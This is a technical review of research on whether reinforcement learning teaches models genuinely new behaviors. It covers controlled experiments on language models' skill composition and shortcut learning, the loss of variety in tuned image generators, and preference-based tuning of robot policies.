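In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that people had worked on for years without success. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely efficient programs can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. In November, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem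 in quantum computing. According to The Quantum Insider (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, the system ran an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. These results show that a whole AI system can go beyond the solutions people have written down, even if it began by imitating human text. They do not show whether the new ideas came mainly from pretraining, RL or days of searching. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the search with the base model in place of the trained one, using the same tools and amount of computing.

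## Controlled tests of whether reinforcement learning builds new behaviors

Developers rarely publish their training data, so when a released model solves a new kind of problem after reinforcement learning (RL), outsiders can't tell whether it had already seen similar solutions. Some researchers avoid this problem by training small models from scratch on data they chose or by teaching an existing model an invented task. In these experiments, RL sometimes built procedures that the starting model almost never used. It usually did so by combining parts the model already had, and only when a few early attempts happened to succeed.

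### Which pretrained behavior RL amplifies

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text that included up to three sets of worked problems. Each set had a recognizable format: TinyGSM used short programs, OpenMathInstruct1 used code in another style, and OpenMathInstruct2 used ordinary language. The researchers then used RL to reward correct answers to grade-school problems and tracked which format the models' answers took.

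A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three sets switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format during its first pass over the problems, which was also when its accuracy rose most. Its pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training. With a KL penalty ten times as strong, the model still gave some answers in ordinary language, its pass@1 was about the same, and its pass@64 held steady.

This looks like the reweighting in the second premise, but the format that was most common at the start did not always become dominant. One base model, pretrained on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, used the OpenMathInstruct1 format for 62 percent of its answers and the TinyGSM format for 28 percent, yet RL shifted it to the TinyGSM format. With eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1, the base model's proportions were similar and its TinyGSM answers were more accurate, but RL settled on the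 OpenMathInstruct1 format and accuracy ended up lower.

Extra copies of one kind of example can therefore make a model lose a better kind during tuning, as the narrowing argument would suggest. But the base model still had the better format, which disappeared only during RL. In another test, models pretrained on more copies of TinyGSM, up to eight, reached higher pass@1 and pass@64 after RL.

### Combining known skills

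Choosing among formats requires no new behavior. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL could produce one. They taught a language model to apply individual functions to strings of letters but withheld combinations of those functions. For example, if $g$ repeats the first letter of a string and $f$ reverses the string, the model learns that $g$ turns "cat" into "ccat" and $f$ turns "cat" into "tac", but never sees that $f(g(\text{cat}))$ is "tacc". After RL, the model could work out unseen combinations, and the researchers concluded that it had learned a new skill by combining old ones.

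In other experiments, having the separate skills was not enough for RL to teach models to combine them. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. If earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two problems, RL improved the model on chains of three to five. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each problem separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL on two separate skills often scored above 69 percent on each, but they almost always failed on problems that required both.

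Training transfers better from combined tasks to individual skills than the other way around. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills. For developers, this suggests rewarding the whole behavior where possible instead of its parts.

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as $2\times2\times3+4$. Replacing the numbers with letters gives the pattern of a solution. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on puzzles with three or four numbers but left out the pattern $A/B+C$ and all its four-number extensions. After RL, the model solved puzzles using the omitted patterns.

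The base model could already write these patterns but rarely used them on puzzles that called for them, even with 512 times the sampling used in training. RL therefore seems to have taught the model when to use a pattern. The model may also have had some practice with the missing patterns, since a Countdown puzzle can have several solutions and the reward did not depend on which one it found.

Some combinations were much harder to learn than others. The trained model's answers were correct 88 percent of the time when it divided one pair of numbers by another pair, but only 61 percent of the time when it divided a single number by an expression containing the other three. In the harder case, the model has to commit to the division before it has written the divisor. Supervised fine-tuning led to the combinations being learned in a different order, so the difficulty comes partly from how RL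 explores.

### A language with known rules

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, point out that Yuan and colleagues started from a large pretrained model. Such a model may already have a general tendency to combine functions, which RL could simply have amplified. To rule this out, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on an invented language.

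The language has 20 letters, and each letter can expand into one to three strings of two to six letters. No string belongs to more than one letter, so every expansion has a unique reverse, called a contraction. Pretraining used random chains of single expansions and contractions, with no goal.

To create each RL problem, a program repeatedly expanded one letter into a word. The model had to contract the word back to the original letter, writing out every step. It received a reward of 1 if the steps were in the right format, each step began where the previous one ended, and the final letter was correct. The reward did not depend on whether the steps in between followed the rules.

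The model could write at most 256 tokens. At level one, a solution that applied one rule at a time fit within this limit. Each higher level required one more step, so at level five such a solution was four steps too long. RL used problems from the first three levels.

To solve the longer problems, the model had to take two kinds of shortcuts that pretraining did not include. Suppose the rules let $c$ expand into $ae$, and $a$ expand into $bc$. The word $bae$ then contracts to $bc$, which contracts to $a$. Writing "$bae$ becomes $a$" in one step is also valid, and the researchers call this a macro contraction. A parallel contraction carries out two independent contractions at once.

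The base model rarely solved the longer problems, even with many attempts. The table shows the share of problems it solved at least once, out of 16 test problems at each level.

| Attempts per problem | All levels | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.25% | 50% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 13.75% | 50% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 17.5% | 62.5% | 18.75% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |

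At the two hardest levels, the base model failed all 32,768 attempts, so its average success rate there was below about one in 11,000, with 95 percent confidence. After RL, the model could solve problems at these levels with 16 attempts each.

With a higher length limit, the base model might have solved some of these problems one rule at a time. RL built a new and shorter way of reaching the answers, but it didn't necessarily make new answers available.

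Because the researchers knew every rule, they could classify each step the model wrote. Early in RL, most successful solutions applied one rule at a time. Macro contractions became more common from about iteration 5,000 and overtook single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500, while parallel contractions spread later. By the end, the model had already used most of its macro contractions at earlier checkpoints, so it was no longer relying on finding new shortcuts by chance.

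### Learning from failed attempts

Since the reward did not depend on valid steps, the model could also have learned to jump to the right letter by breaking the rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared RL on the same problems with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate only its successful attempts. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then leveled off, and RL's advantage was largest on the hardest problems. Rejection fine-tuning also produced many invalid shortcuts, while RL produced fewer of these and found more valid ones.

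Their explanation is that RL also learns from failures. Suppose $n$ of $G$ attempts at a problem succeed, and a particular kind of step appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Adding up the group-relative advantages $A$ of all the attempts that contain the step gives

$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}\right).$$

If two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in one success and both failures, the total is $2\,(0.5-1)=-1$, so RL makes that step less likely. Rejection fine-tuning would copy both successes, including the one with the invalid step, and ignore the failures.

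This explanation is limited, since the researchers also show that with unlimited samples and very small updates, both methods push the model in the same direction. The difference arises because real training uses small groups, here four attempts per problem, and repeats its updates many times.

### The pretraining that shortcuts require

RL built shortcuts from only some base models. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied the weight given to contractions in the pretraining data. If a word allowed three expansions and one contraction, the next step was a contraction with probability 1/4 at a weight of 1 and 4/7 at a weight of 4. Models pretrained with higher weights developed shortcuts earlier and used them more during RL. With low weights, shortcuts never became established.

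A higher weight makes contractions both more frequent and more likely to follow one another. To separate these effects, the researchers built a dataset with about as many contractions as one of the higher-weight datasets but fewer in a row. The model pretrained on it behaved like a low-weight model. The pretraining data therefore had to contain contractions in sequence, not just enough of them, before RL could compress those sequences into shortcuts.

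Contrary to the narrowing argument, then, imitation data can widen the range of behaviors that tuning reaches, even when the data never show the final behavior. Two datasets with the same proportion of contractions gave RL very different starting points, so how often a skill appears in the data poorly predicts what RL can build from that data.

### The same test on a pretrained model

In the invented language, each shortcut is a fixed string of letters, which a model could memorize. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore ran a second test with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model about a hundred times larger. The task was to simplify circuits made of logical operations such as "and" and "exclusive or". They replaced the operations' names with meaningless symbols and used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to remove one operation at a time. They then used RL to reward correct final answers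 of up to 128 tokens.

The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits that were short enough to finish within the limit by working one operation at a time. It rarely solved longer circuits, even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at the four harder levels, with 16 attempts each. Every success at these levels used at least one valid shortcut that removed several operations at once.

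Since variable names changed from problem to problem, the model could not repeat memorized strings. In all 42 test circuits where they were relevant, it correctly applied two shortcuts that the RL problems had required. In 7 of 9 circuits, it also applied a related shortcut that training had never required, simplifying "$X$ or ($Y$ exclusive-or $Y$)" to $X$. But it did not simplify "($X$ and $Y$) or $X$" to $X$ in any of the 11 circuits where it could have. The first three shortcuts all remove an expression that always has the same value, and the last has a different structure. The model therefore transferred what it had learned to a similar new shortcut, but not to a structurally different one.

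### Knowing every part is not enough

Qu argues that these results conflict because of different starting points, and distinguishes three cases. In amplification, the model already produces complete solutions, and RL makes them more common. In a composition-limited case, the model can carry out each part of a solution but rarely or never combines them. In an acquisition-limited case, it lacks at least one part. In the mug example, the robot might already lift by the rim sometimes, might be able to grip a rim and lift a mug but never do both in one attempt, or might be unable to hold a thin edge at all.

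Qu tested whether reinforcement learning (RL) builds new behaviors using two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, turning 58213 into 82135. The other adds 3 to the first digit, wrapping around after 9, and turns 58213 into 88213. Three small language models learned both operations by supervised fine-tuning, and some versions also saw 100 or 300 examples of combinations. Each test problem combined two to four operations and used both kinds. RL rewarded a model only if every step was correct.

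| Starting model | Combination examples | Pass@1 before and after RL | Pass@64 before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

All three models performed the separate operations almost perfectly, but both Qwen models learned nothing from RL without examples that combined the operations. This directly supports the third premise. A hundred of these examples were enough for RL to produce a large gain in Qwen3-1.7B, and pass@64 rose along with pass@1.

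Gemma also fits this pattern, although it appeared to improve from zero. RL needed some successes to start from, but very few were enough. Qu looked back at the training problems and found that before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts each, or roughly one success in 20,000 attempts. A test of 150 problems with 64 attempts each would miss a success rate that low more than half the time.

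It's less clear that knowing each operation separately matters. After Qu taught Qwen3-1.7B only the first operation and then gave it 300 examples combining both, the model failed every test of the second operation alone. RL still raised its pass@1 on combinations from 0.3 to 17.2 percent. The model had apparently learned to use the second operation only inside longer solutions. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that testing the operations separately predicts the effect of RL better than sampling complete solutions does.

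### When rewards favor the right steps

Even if a model sometimes samples complete solutions, it may not learn the right one through RL. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) analyzes a model that chooses one skill from a fixed set at each step. Training changes only how often the model chooses each skill, so in this theory the second premise holds for individual steps.

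Reweighting single steps can still make a new sequence common. If a model's chance of choosing the right skill rises from 30 to 95 percent at each of ten steps, its chance of getting the whole sequence right rises from about one in 170,000 to 60 percent.

The direction of training depends on what Barzilai and colleagues call the task-advantage ratio:

$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{the model chooses this skill at this step})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{it chooses another})}.$$

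On average, training makes the skill more likely if $\rho$ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. If the right skill has a clear advantage at every step throughout training, the number of updates needed grows roughly as the square of the number of steps.

That result doesn't count failed attempts, because the analysis uses only successful ones and assumes that the program keeps sampling until it finds one. Training may therefore need an impractical number of attempts even if the number of updates is manageable. Suppose a model chooses the right skill 30 percent of the time, and each wrong choice halves the chance of success. With ten steps, about one attempt in 74 succeeds. With 50 steps, about one in two billion does.

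In some problems, getting one step right barely raises the chance of a correct final answer. One example is a puzzle whose answer depends on a hidden selection of bits. Any wrong selection gives the right answer half the time, so a correct choice about one bit helps only when all the other choices are also correct. With 20 bits and a model that starts by guessing, a correct choice multiplies the chance of success by only about $1+1/524{,}000$.

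The base model can also determine whether RL finds the best solution. Suppose an answer takes two steps, and at each step the model chooses method A with probability $p$ and method B otherwise. Using A twice always works, using B twice works on half the problems, and mixing them never works. If the model chooses A first, it succeeds with probability $p$. If it chooses B first, it succeeds with probability $(1-p)/2$. A has the advantage only when

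$$p>\frac{1-p}{2},\qquad\text{that is, when } p>\tfrac13.$$

At $p=0.4$, the model ends up using A and succeeds every time. At $p=0.3$, it ends up using B and succeeds half the time. In that case, RL removes the best solution, using A twice, even though the model initially sampled it in 9 percent of its attempts. In this example, a modest shift in the base model's habits changes which method it uses after tuning.

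### RL before and after supervised fine-tuning

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, examined how the order of training affects what RL does. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematical, and saved checkpoints. They then trained two versions of each checkpoint, one with RL directly and the other with supervised fine-tuning followed by RL.

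After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised pass@1 on grade-school problems from about 2 to about 18 percent, and pass@32 also rose. When fine-tuning came first, as is usual, it raised pass@32 substantially, and RL then raised pass@1 further but lowered pass@32 slightly. Bansal and colleagues conclude that RL without prior fine-tuning expands what a model can do, and that sharpening appears only when fine-tuning comes first.

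From about 10 billion tokens of pretraining onward, direct RL and fine-tuning followed by RL reached about the same pass@32. Direct RL started from a lower level and had more to gain, whereas in the usual order, fine-tuning had already supplied the gain before RL began. The experiment shows that whether RL counts as "expansion" or "sharpening" depends on which model is the baseline, but not that fine-tuning prevented RL from finding solutions it would otherwise have found.

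Pass@32 may also allow too few attempts, since base models in the previous section sometimes needed more than 32 to overtake their RL versions. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, RL failed to improve the model with some random seeds, and the reported scores come from the runs that worked.

The same study also has more direct evidence about imitation data. Ordinary fine-tuning used one worked solution per problem. When the researchers used all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, fine-tuning alone gave higher pass@8 and pass@32 than either direct RL or RL after fine-tuning. More imitation data widened the model's range in this study because the added examples showed different ways to solve the same problems.

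Pretraining data had a similar effect on harder, competition-style problems, where direct RL was initially less effective than fine-tuning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to pretraining made the gains from RL much larger. Enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters improved its scores before RL but did not increase the gains from RL. Checkpoints with higher pass@k before RL generally had higher pass@k afterward.

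The researchers also combined the two methods by averaging an RL update with a fine-tuning update at every step. This gave the highest pass@32 of any method that used one solution per problem, but a lower pass@1 than either method alone.

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit from pretraining data at a larger scale in *Front-Loading Reasoning*. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. One model was trained only on general text, code and mathematics, while a fifth of the data for the others was worked reasoning. The models with reasoning data remained more accurate after fine-tuning and RL, and fine-tuning the other model more intensively did not close the gap. During pretraining, a large and varied set of reasoning examples helped more than a small, carefully selected one. These comparisons measured accuracy, so they do not show how many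 different solutions each model could produce.

### Bringing solutions within reach

If RL learns nothing because no attempt succeeds, developers can first add a few examples that make success possible. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested this with chains of four string functions. Direct RL stayed below 3 percent accuracy, despite using up to twice as many tokens as the method that trained on examples of combinations before RL. With that method, accuracy was about 40 percent before RL and about 50 percent afterward, so most of the improvement came from the examples.

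*Composition-RL* (2026) uses more realistic problems. It joins pairs of existing problems so that the model needs the answer to the first to solve the second, then trains the model on the combined problems with RL. On chains of three problems, longer than those in training, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4 percent, compared with 40.3 percent after RL on ordinary problems. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4 percent, compared with 58.5 percent. These are average scores for single attempts, so the gains could come from sharpening, expansion or both.

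A curriculum can also add examples only where the model needs them. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled each training problem up to 256 times to find the ones a model could barely solve or not solve at all. A teacher supplied worked solutions to 20 of these problems, and the model trained on these solutions before RL. They repeated this process three times for each of five models.

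Curriculum training raised the models' average pass@256 on three math benchmarks by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while standard RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, the base versions failed a total of 538 test problems in all 256 attempts at each. The curriculum versions solved 226 of these and failed only 38 that the base versions had solved, a difference too large to be due to chance.

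The teacher's solutions brought in outside information, so the gains do not show that RL alone expands a model's abilities. Some of the gains may also come from more answers finishing properly. Before the curriculum, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model designed for long reasoning, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 16.7 percent with 256 attempts. Scores that low suggest its answers often ran out of space or had the wrong format. Even so, 20 examples per round is very little data if it lets RL work on problems it previously could not learn from.

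### From small models to large ones

Experiments on synthetic tasks can show that RL is able to build a new procedure, but not how often it does so when a company trains a large model. Researchers design these tasks to have a few known parts and a result that a program can check. Most things people ask of a language model have no agreed list of parts. For example, nobody can say which skills make up good advice, so researchers can't test whether a model has all of them before tuning starts.

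It is also much harder to establish that a behavior is new in a large model. The circuit experiment used meaningless symbols to hide the names of the logical operations, but Qwen3-4B's pretraining data probably included Boolean algebra, which could have contributed to the shortcuts it developed. Only the experiment with a small model trained from scratch rules this out, and that model's data used only 20 letters.

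Model size can also change which format RL favors. When Zhao and colleagues pretrained their two sizes of model on the same three sets of worked problems, RL moved the smaller one to TinyGSM's short programs and the larger one to ordinary language. Before RL, ordinary language was the larger model's least common format and was less accurate than the TinyGSM format. A developer could have used the smaller model to predict that one format would take over in the larger one, but would have predicted the wrong format.

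Failures in small experiments are especially hard to extrapolate. Gemma learned from a success rate of around one in 20,000, while the two Qwen models, for which Qu observed no successes, learned nothing. A larger model might succeed slightly more often, or its developer might run far more attempts, and either could be enough for RL to work.

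## How far tuning moves image generators and robot policies

Image generators and robot policies output continuous quantities, so tuning can change their behavior by degrees. A robot can learn to lift an object slightly higher in each round of training, and each higher lift makes the next one easier to find. Tuning can therefore get around the third premise, that it cannot teach what the policy never samples, at least for preferences such as higher, faster or farther. With image generators, researchers have mostly documented a different problem, in which tuning removes kinds of pictures the starting model could draw.

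### Rewarding the steps of an image generator

An image generator removes noise in many small steps, and reinforcement learning (RL) treats each step as an action. The state is the current noisy image $x_t$, the prompt $c$ and the step number, and the action is the slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$. The only reward is a reward model's score for the finished image.

To learn from that score, the program has to know how probable each step was. It therefore adds a little fresh noise at every step, so that the next image follows a bell curve around the network's prediction $\mu_\theta$:

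$$\log \pi_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=-\frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,c)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{constant}.$$

The generator draws several pictures for one prompt, and the group-relative update described earlier compares their scores. Training moves the network's prediction at each step toward the step the sampler took if the picture scored above the group's average, and away from it if the picture scored below. Suppose the added noise happens to give one portrait softer lighting, and the reward model scores it highly. The network then learns to produce softer lighting without that noise.

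Because many reward models are neural networks, other methods can calculate which small change to a picture would raise its score and use that to adjust the generator. The generator doesn't have to produce a better sample first, so this is another exception to the third premise. But these methods can also push the generator toward anything the reward model overrates, including pictures unlike any that people have judged.

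In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the formula for the KL-regularized optimum to images. As the KL penalty shrinks to zero, all the probability moves to the single highest-scoring image. They add that even with a penalty, almost nothing in the training signal brings back a kind of image that the generator has nearly stopped producing.

### Losing pictures that users ask for

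In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in FLUX.1-dev, the largest of the image generators compared earlier. They tuned it with HPS-v2.1, a reward model that was trained on human preferences and tends to overrate smooth, glossy pictures. They call the result preference mode collapse.

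Their test, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, divided equally among faces, artistic styles, layouts and tone (such as lighting and color). Each prompt names the attribute the picture should have, so the test measures whether a generator can produce variety on request, rather than how much its pictures vary when the prompt doesn't specify an attribute. The table compares the starting model with versions tuned by four methods.

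| Measure | Starting model | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | SRPO | D²-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (lower is better) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 | 0.259 | 0.251 |
| Styles | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.234 | 0.253 |
| Layouts | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| Tone | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.352 | 0.412 |

Tuning with Flow-GRPO, which uses the group-relative update, cut the starting model's score for styles by three quarters and its score for tone by more than half. The tuned model drew nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people, and kept its usual look when prompts asked for black and white. This is worse for users than the narrow defaults described earlier, because they can no longer get a different picture by asking for one.

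Much of the loss came from the choice of reward. With a second reward for matching the prompt, Flow-GRPO regained about 60 to 70 percent of what it had lost on styles, layouts and tone, and everything it had lost on faces. The generator also gained less on HPS-v2.1 in that run, so part of the recovery may reflect weaker tuning toward that reward. Tuning doesn't always reduce variety, since SRPO, which used only HPS-v2.1, beat the starting model on three of the four measures.

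D²-Align, the researchers' own method, corrects the reward. HPS-v2.1 converts the prompt and the picture into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and scores how closely they point in the same direction. The researchers noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt of a glossy picture lowered its score, bringing it closer to human judgment. They replaced the hand-picked word with a learned vector $b$. If $e_+$ and $e_-$ are the prompt's embedding plus and minus $b$, each rescaled to length 1, the adjusted prompt is

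$$\tilde e=e_-+1.5\,(e_+-e_-).$$

Apart from the rescaling, this adds $2b$ to the prompt's embedding. The first stage of training freezes the generator and finds the $b$ that gives its pictures the highest adjusted score. The second stage freezes $b$ and tunes the generator on that score.

D²-Align scored above the starting model on all four measures, and 41 percent above it for styles. That could mean the generator makes new kinds of picture or that it follows prompts more reliably. Its separate prompt-matching score also rose, from 0.315 to 0.323, which fits the second explanation. To show that a style was new, researchers would have to generate many pictures per prompt with the starting model and find none in that style. New styles are possible in principle, because the reward model was trained on its own set of pictures and can pass on some of what it learned. The scores are better evidence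 that D²-Align avoided a loss than that it added anything.

### A bonus for being different

Liu and colleagues tried to preserve variety while tuning two versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Their method, DRIFT, generates twice as many pictures as it needs and learns from a group of similar ones, which leaves out outliers with extreme rewards. It also adds noise to the prompt's embedding and gives each picture a bonus for differing from the others in its group.

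The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore, another reward model trained on human preferences. The researchers measured how different the pictures looked on average and estimated the effective number of distinct ones. The starting model scores exactly 1 on recall, which suggests recall measures how much of the starting model's range a tuned model still covers.

| Model | Reward | Average difference | Effective number | Recall |
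|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.27 | 0.75 | 79 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary RL | 0.59 | 0.38 | 37 | 0.20 |
| RL with a KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.42 | 44 | 0.29 |
| DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.57 | 45 | 0.30 |

DRIFT kept about half of the average difference that ordinary RL lost, but only about a fifth of the lost effective number of pictures and an eighth of the lost recall. The first measure favors DRIFT because DRIFT's bonus uses it too. On the other two, a KL penalty did nearly as well, but with a much lower reward. The pattern was similar for the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where DRIFT kept about a third of the lost average difference, a fifth of the lost effective number and a ninth of the lost recall.

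The researchers also offer a proof that the bonus doesn't change which policy is optimal. At each step, the generator earns the change in $d$, a measure of how much its picture differs from the others. Over all $T$ steps, these changes add up to

$$\gamma^T d(x_0),$$

where $x_0$ is the finished picture and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. A bonus like this leaves the optimum alone only if its total is the same for every finished picture, and here the total is larger for unusual ones. Suppose one picture earns 1.0 from the reward model and 0.2 for being different, while another earns 0.9 and 0.5. With equal weights and no discount, the second picture wins by 1.4 to 1.2, although the reward model prefers the first. The bonus does change the target, and that is how it can preserve variety.

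DRIFT works during tuning, so it mainly keeps variety that the starting model had. Some of its pictures could lie outside the starting model's range, but these measures would not distinguish a new style from a distorted image. DRIFT caps the bonus partly because low-quality pictures can receive a large one.

### Choosing a robot's noise

For robots, the most conservative form of tuning leaves the policy's weights alone. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, treat a diffusion policy as a fixed function that turns a camera view $s$ and some noise $w$ into an action:

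$$a=\pi(s,w).$$

The robot normally draws $w$ at random. Diffusion steering (DSRL) instead trains a much smaller network to choose $w$, using rewards from the robot's attempts. In some cases, the success rate rose from 20 to 90 percent in fewer than 50 attempts.

DSRL can only select actions that some noise value produces, but these include actions that ordinary sampling would almost never produce. A single number in the noise exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million draws, while the steering network can output 5 every time. The resulting actions may not be useful, because the policy learned to produce sensible actions from ordinary noise. There may also be actions that no noise value produces.

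Steering can do little for a policy that imitation has collapsed. The collapsed Push-T policies described earlier produced only a few distinct movements, so a network choosing their noise would have few movements to select from. This is the strongest case for the narrowing argument, because losing behaviors during imitation directly limits what this form of tuning can reach.

### Keeping several modes

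Steering toward a reward can itself leave a robot with one way of doing a task. Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, try to prevent this by giving the steering network a code $z$ at the start of each attempt. Another network, $q$, tries to guess the code from the situations the robot reaches. The reward becomes

$$r_{\text{task}}+\lambda\left(\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)\right),$$

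where $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that code and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose there are two equally likely codes. If both lead to the same handle lift, the guesser can do no better than chance and the bonus is zero. If one leads to a handle lift and the other to a rim lift, the guesser can identify the code with near certainty, and the bonus approaches $0.69\lambda$. Training uses only the bonus at first, so that the codes can come to produce different behaviors before the task reward favors one of them.

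Longhini and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot arms and a walking robot. It succeeded at least as often as standard tuning and kept more of the policy's modes. The method assumes that the starting policy already has several modes and that different noise values lead to them. It also rewards any difference the guesser can recognize, including ones the owner may not care about, so two codes might come to mean lifting on the left and lifting slightly farther left.

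### Moving toward a chosen mode

Sometimes the owner wants fewer modes. *Behavior Uncloning* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has learned to hand over a knife both handle-first and blade-first. The paper's method, MoRE, changes the policy's weights so that it uses only acceptable modes.

First, a classifier learns to recognize the modes from labeled attempts or demonstrations. If $q_i$ is the probability the classifier gives to mode $i$ and $S$ is the set of acceptable modes, training then lowers

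$$-\log\sum_{i\in S}q_i$$

on examples of unwanted modes. It does this only while the classifier gives the unwanted mode less than half the probability, because after that point the robot has usually committed to it. At the same time, training continues to imitate acceptable examples so that the robot doesn't forget the task. The finished policy runs without the classifier.

The table shows how often a simulated robot completed the task in the requested way, averaged over the possible requests.

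| Task | Starting policy | Preference learning | MoRE | Retrained on acceptable demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 50.0% | 90.3% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| Pushing past a wall | 37.0% | 50.7% | 80.7% | 78.0% |
| Pushing between pillars | 21.5% | 49.5% | 72.3% | 72.5% |
| Four-legged robot | 50.0% | 67.7% | 84.3% | 100.0% |

MoRE raised the average by 44 percentage points with fewer than 500 training steps for each request. The starting scores are low partly because a policy that always completes Push-T but ignores the request will average 50 percent over the two directions, however it divides its attempts between them. This policy split its attempts 54 to 46 before tuning, so both modes were already common. MoRE's success therefore fits the second premise, that tuning mostly reweights existing modes.

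When the researchers dropped the classifier from the four-legged robot's tuning and kept only the imitation of acceptable examples, the robot still followed the requested route just 49 percent of the time. This short round of further imitation did little to remove the unwanted mode, although retraining from scratch on the same kind of data removed it completely. The full method, which included the classifier, however, lowered the robot's rate of completing the task by any route from 100 to about 85 percent.

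### Small corrections to a frozen policy

A learned correction can take a robot outside the set of actions that its starting policy produces. In *From Prior to Pro*, Sun and Song (2026) freeze a pretrained policy and train a small network to adjust its output:

$$a=\pi(s,w)+\delta(s,w).$$

The DICE-RL method also trains a network to estimate the value of each action. The robot carries out whichever of several corrected actions has the highest estimate. Training penalizes the squared size of the correction $\delta$, but drops the penalty when the estimate shows an improvement and the robot's results support it.

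Sun and Song describe the aim as contraction, in which imitation supplies a broad range of plausible actions and RL concentrates the policy on those that succeed. They stop imitation training early to preserve that range, and report improvements on four simulated tasks and on fitting a belt with a real robot. The method is by design close to the second premise, though the corrections can fix errors that the starting policy always makes.

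The corrections are better suited to improving a grip than to finding a different one. If the gripper closes a few millimeters too high on the handle, moving it down makes each attempt a little more likely to succeed. But the robot might have to pass through positions where the gripper closes on nothing to get from the handle to the rim. Estimated value would fall at those positions, so gradual improvement would probably stop at the handle.

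### Higher, faster and farther

*PrefPI*, the method that shifts a robot's policy over repeated rounds of preferences, aims for behavior outside the policy's effective support. After each batch of attempts, the user selects the best ones. The network then learns to predict movements in two ways, one based on the selected attempts and the other on all successful attempts so far. If $v_1$ and $v_0$ are these predictions, the robot follows

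$$v=v_0+5\,(v_1-v_0),$$

which goes past the selected attempts in the direction that separates them from the rest.

Suppose a robot's lifts average 15 cm, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The highest 40 percent average about 16 cm. If both groups followed bell curves with the same spread, a factor of 5 would move the average to 20 cm, although the user has probably never seen a lift that high. Real policies are less regular, so the robot collects new attempts and preferences after each step.

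The researchers tested this on a real robot arm picking up a cube and placing it on a plate. Their starting model, a large pretrained robot model called PI0.5, failed every time until they trained it on 100 demonstrations. Users then preferred attempts that carried the cube higher, and after three rounds of 50 attempts the height rose from 10.7 to 19.8 cm. In separate tests, five rounds of 30 attempts cut the time per task from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds, and further rounds with another preference made the robot throw the cube 4.5 times as far. Success stayed above 90 percent in most rounds.

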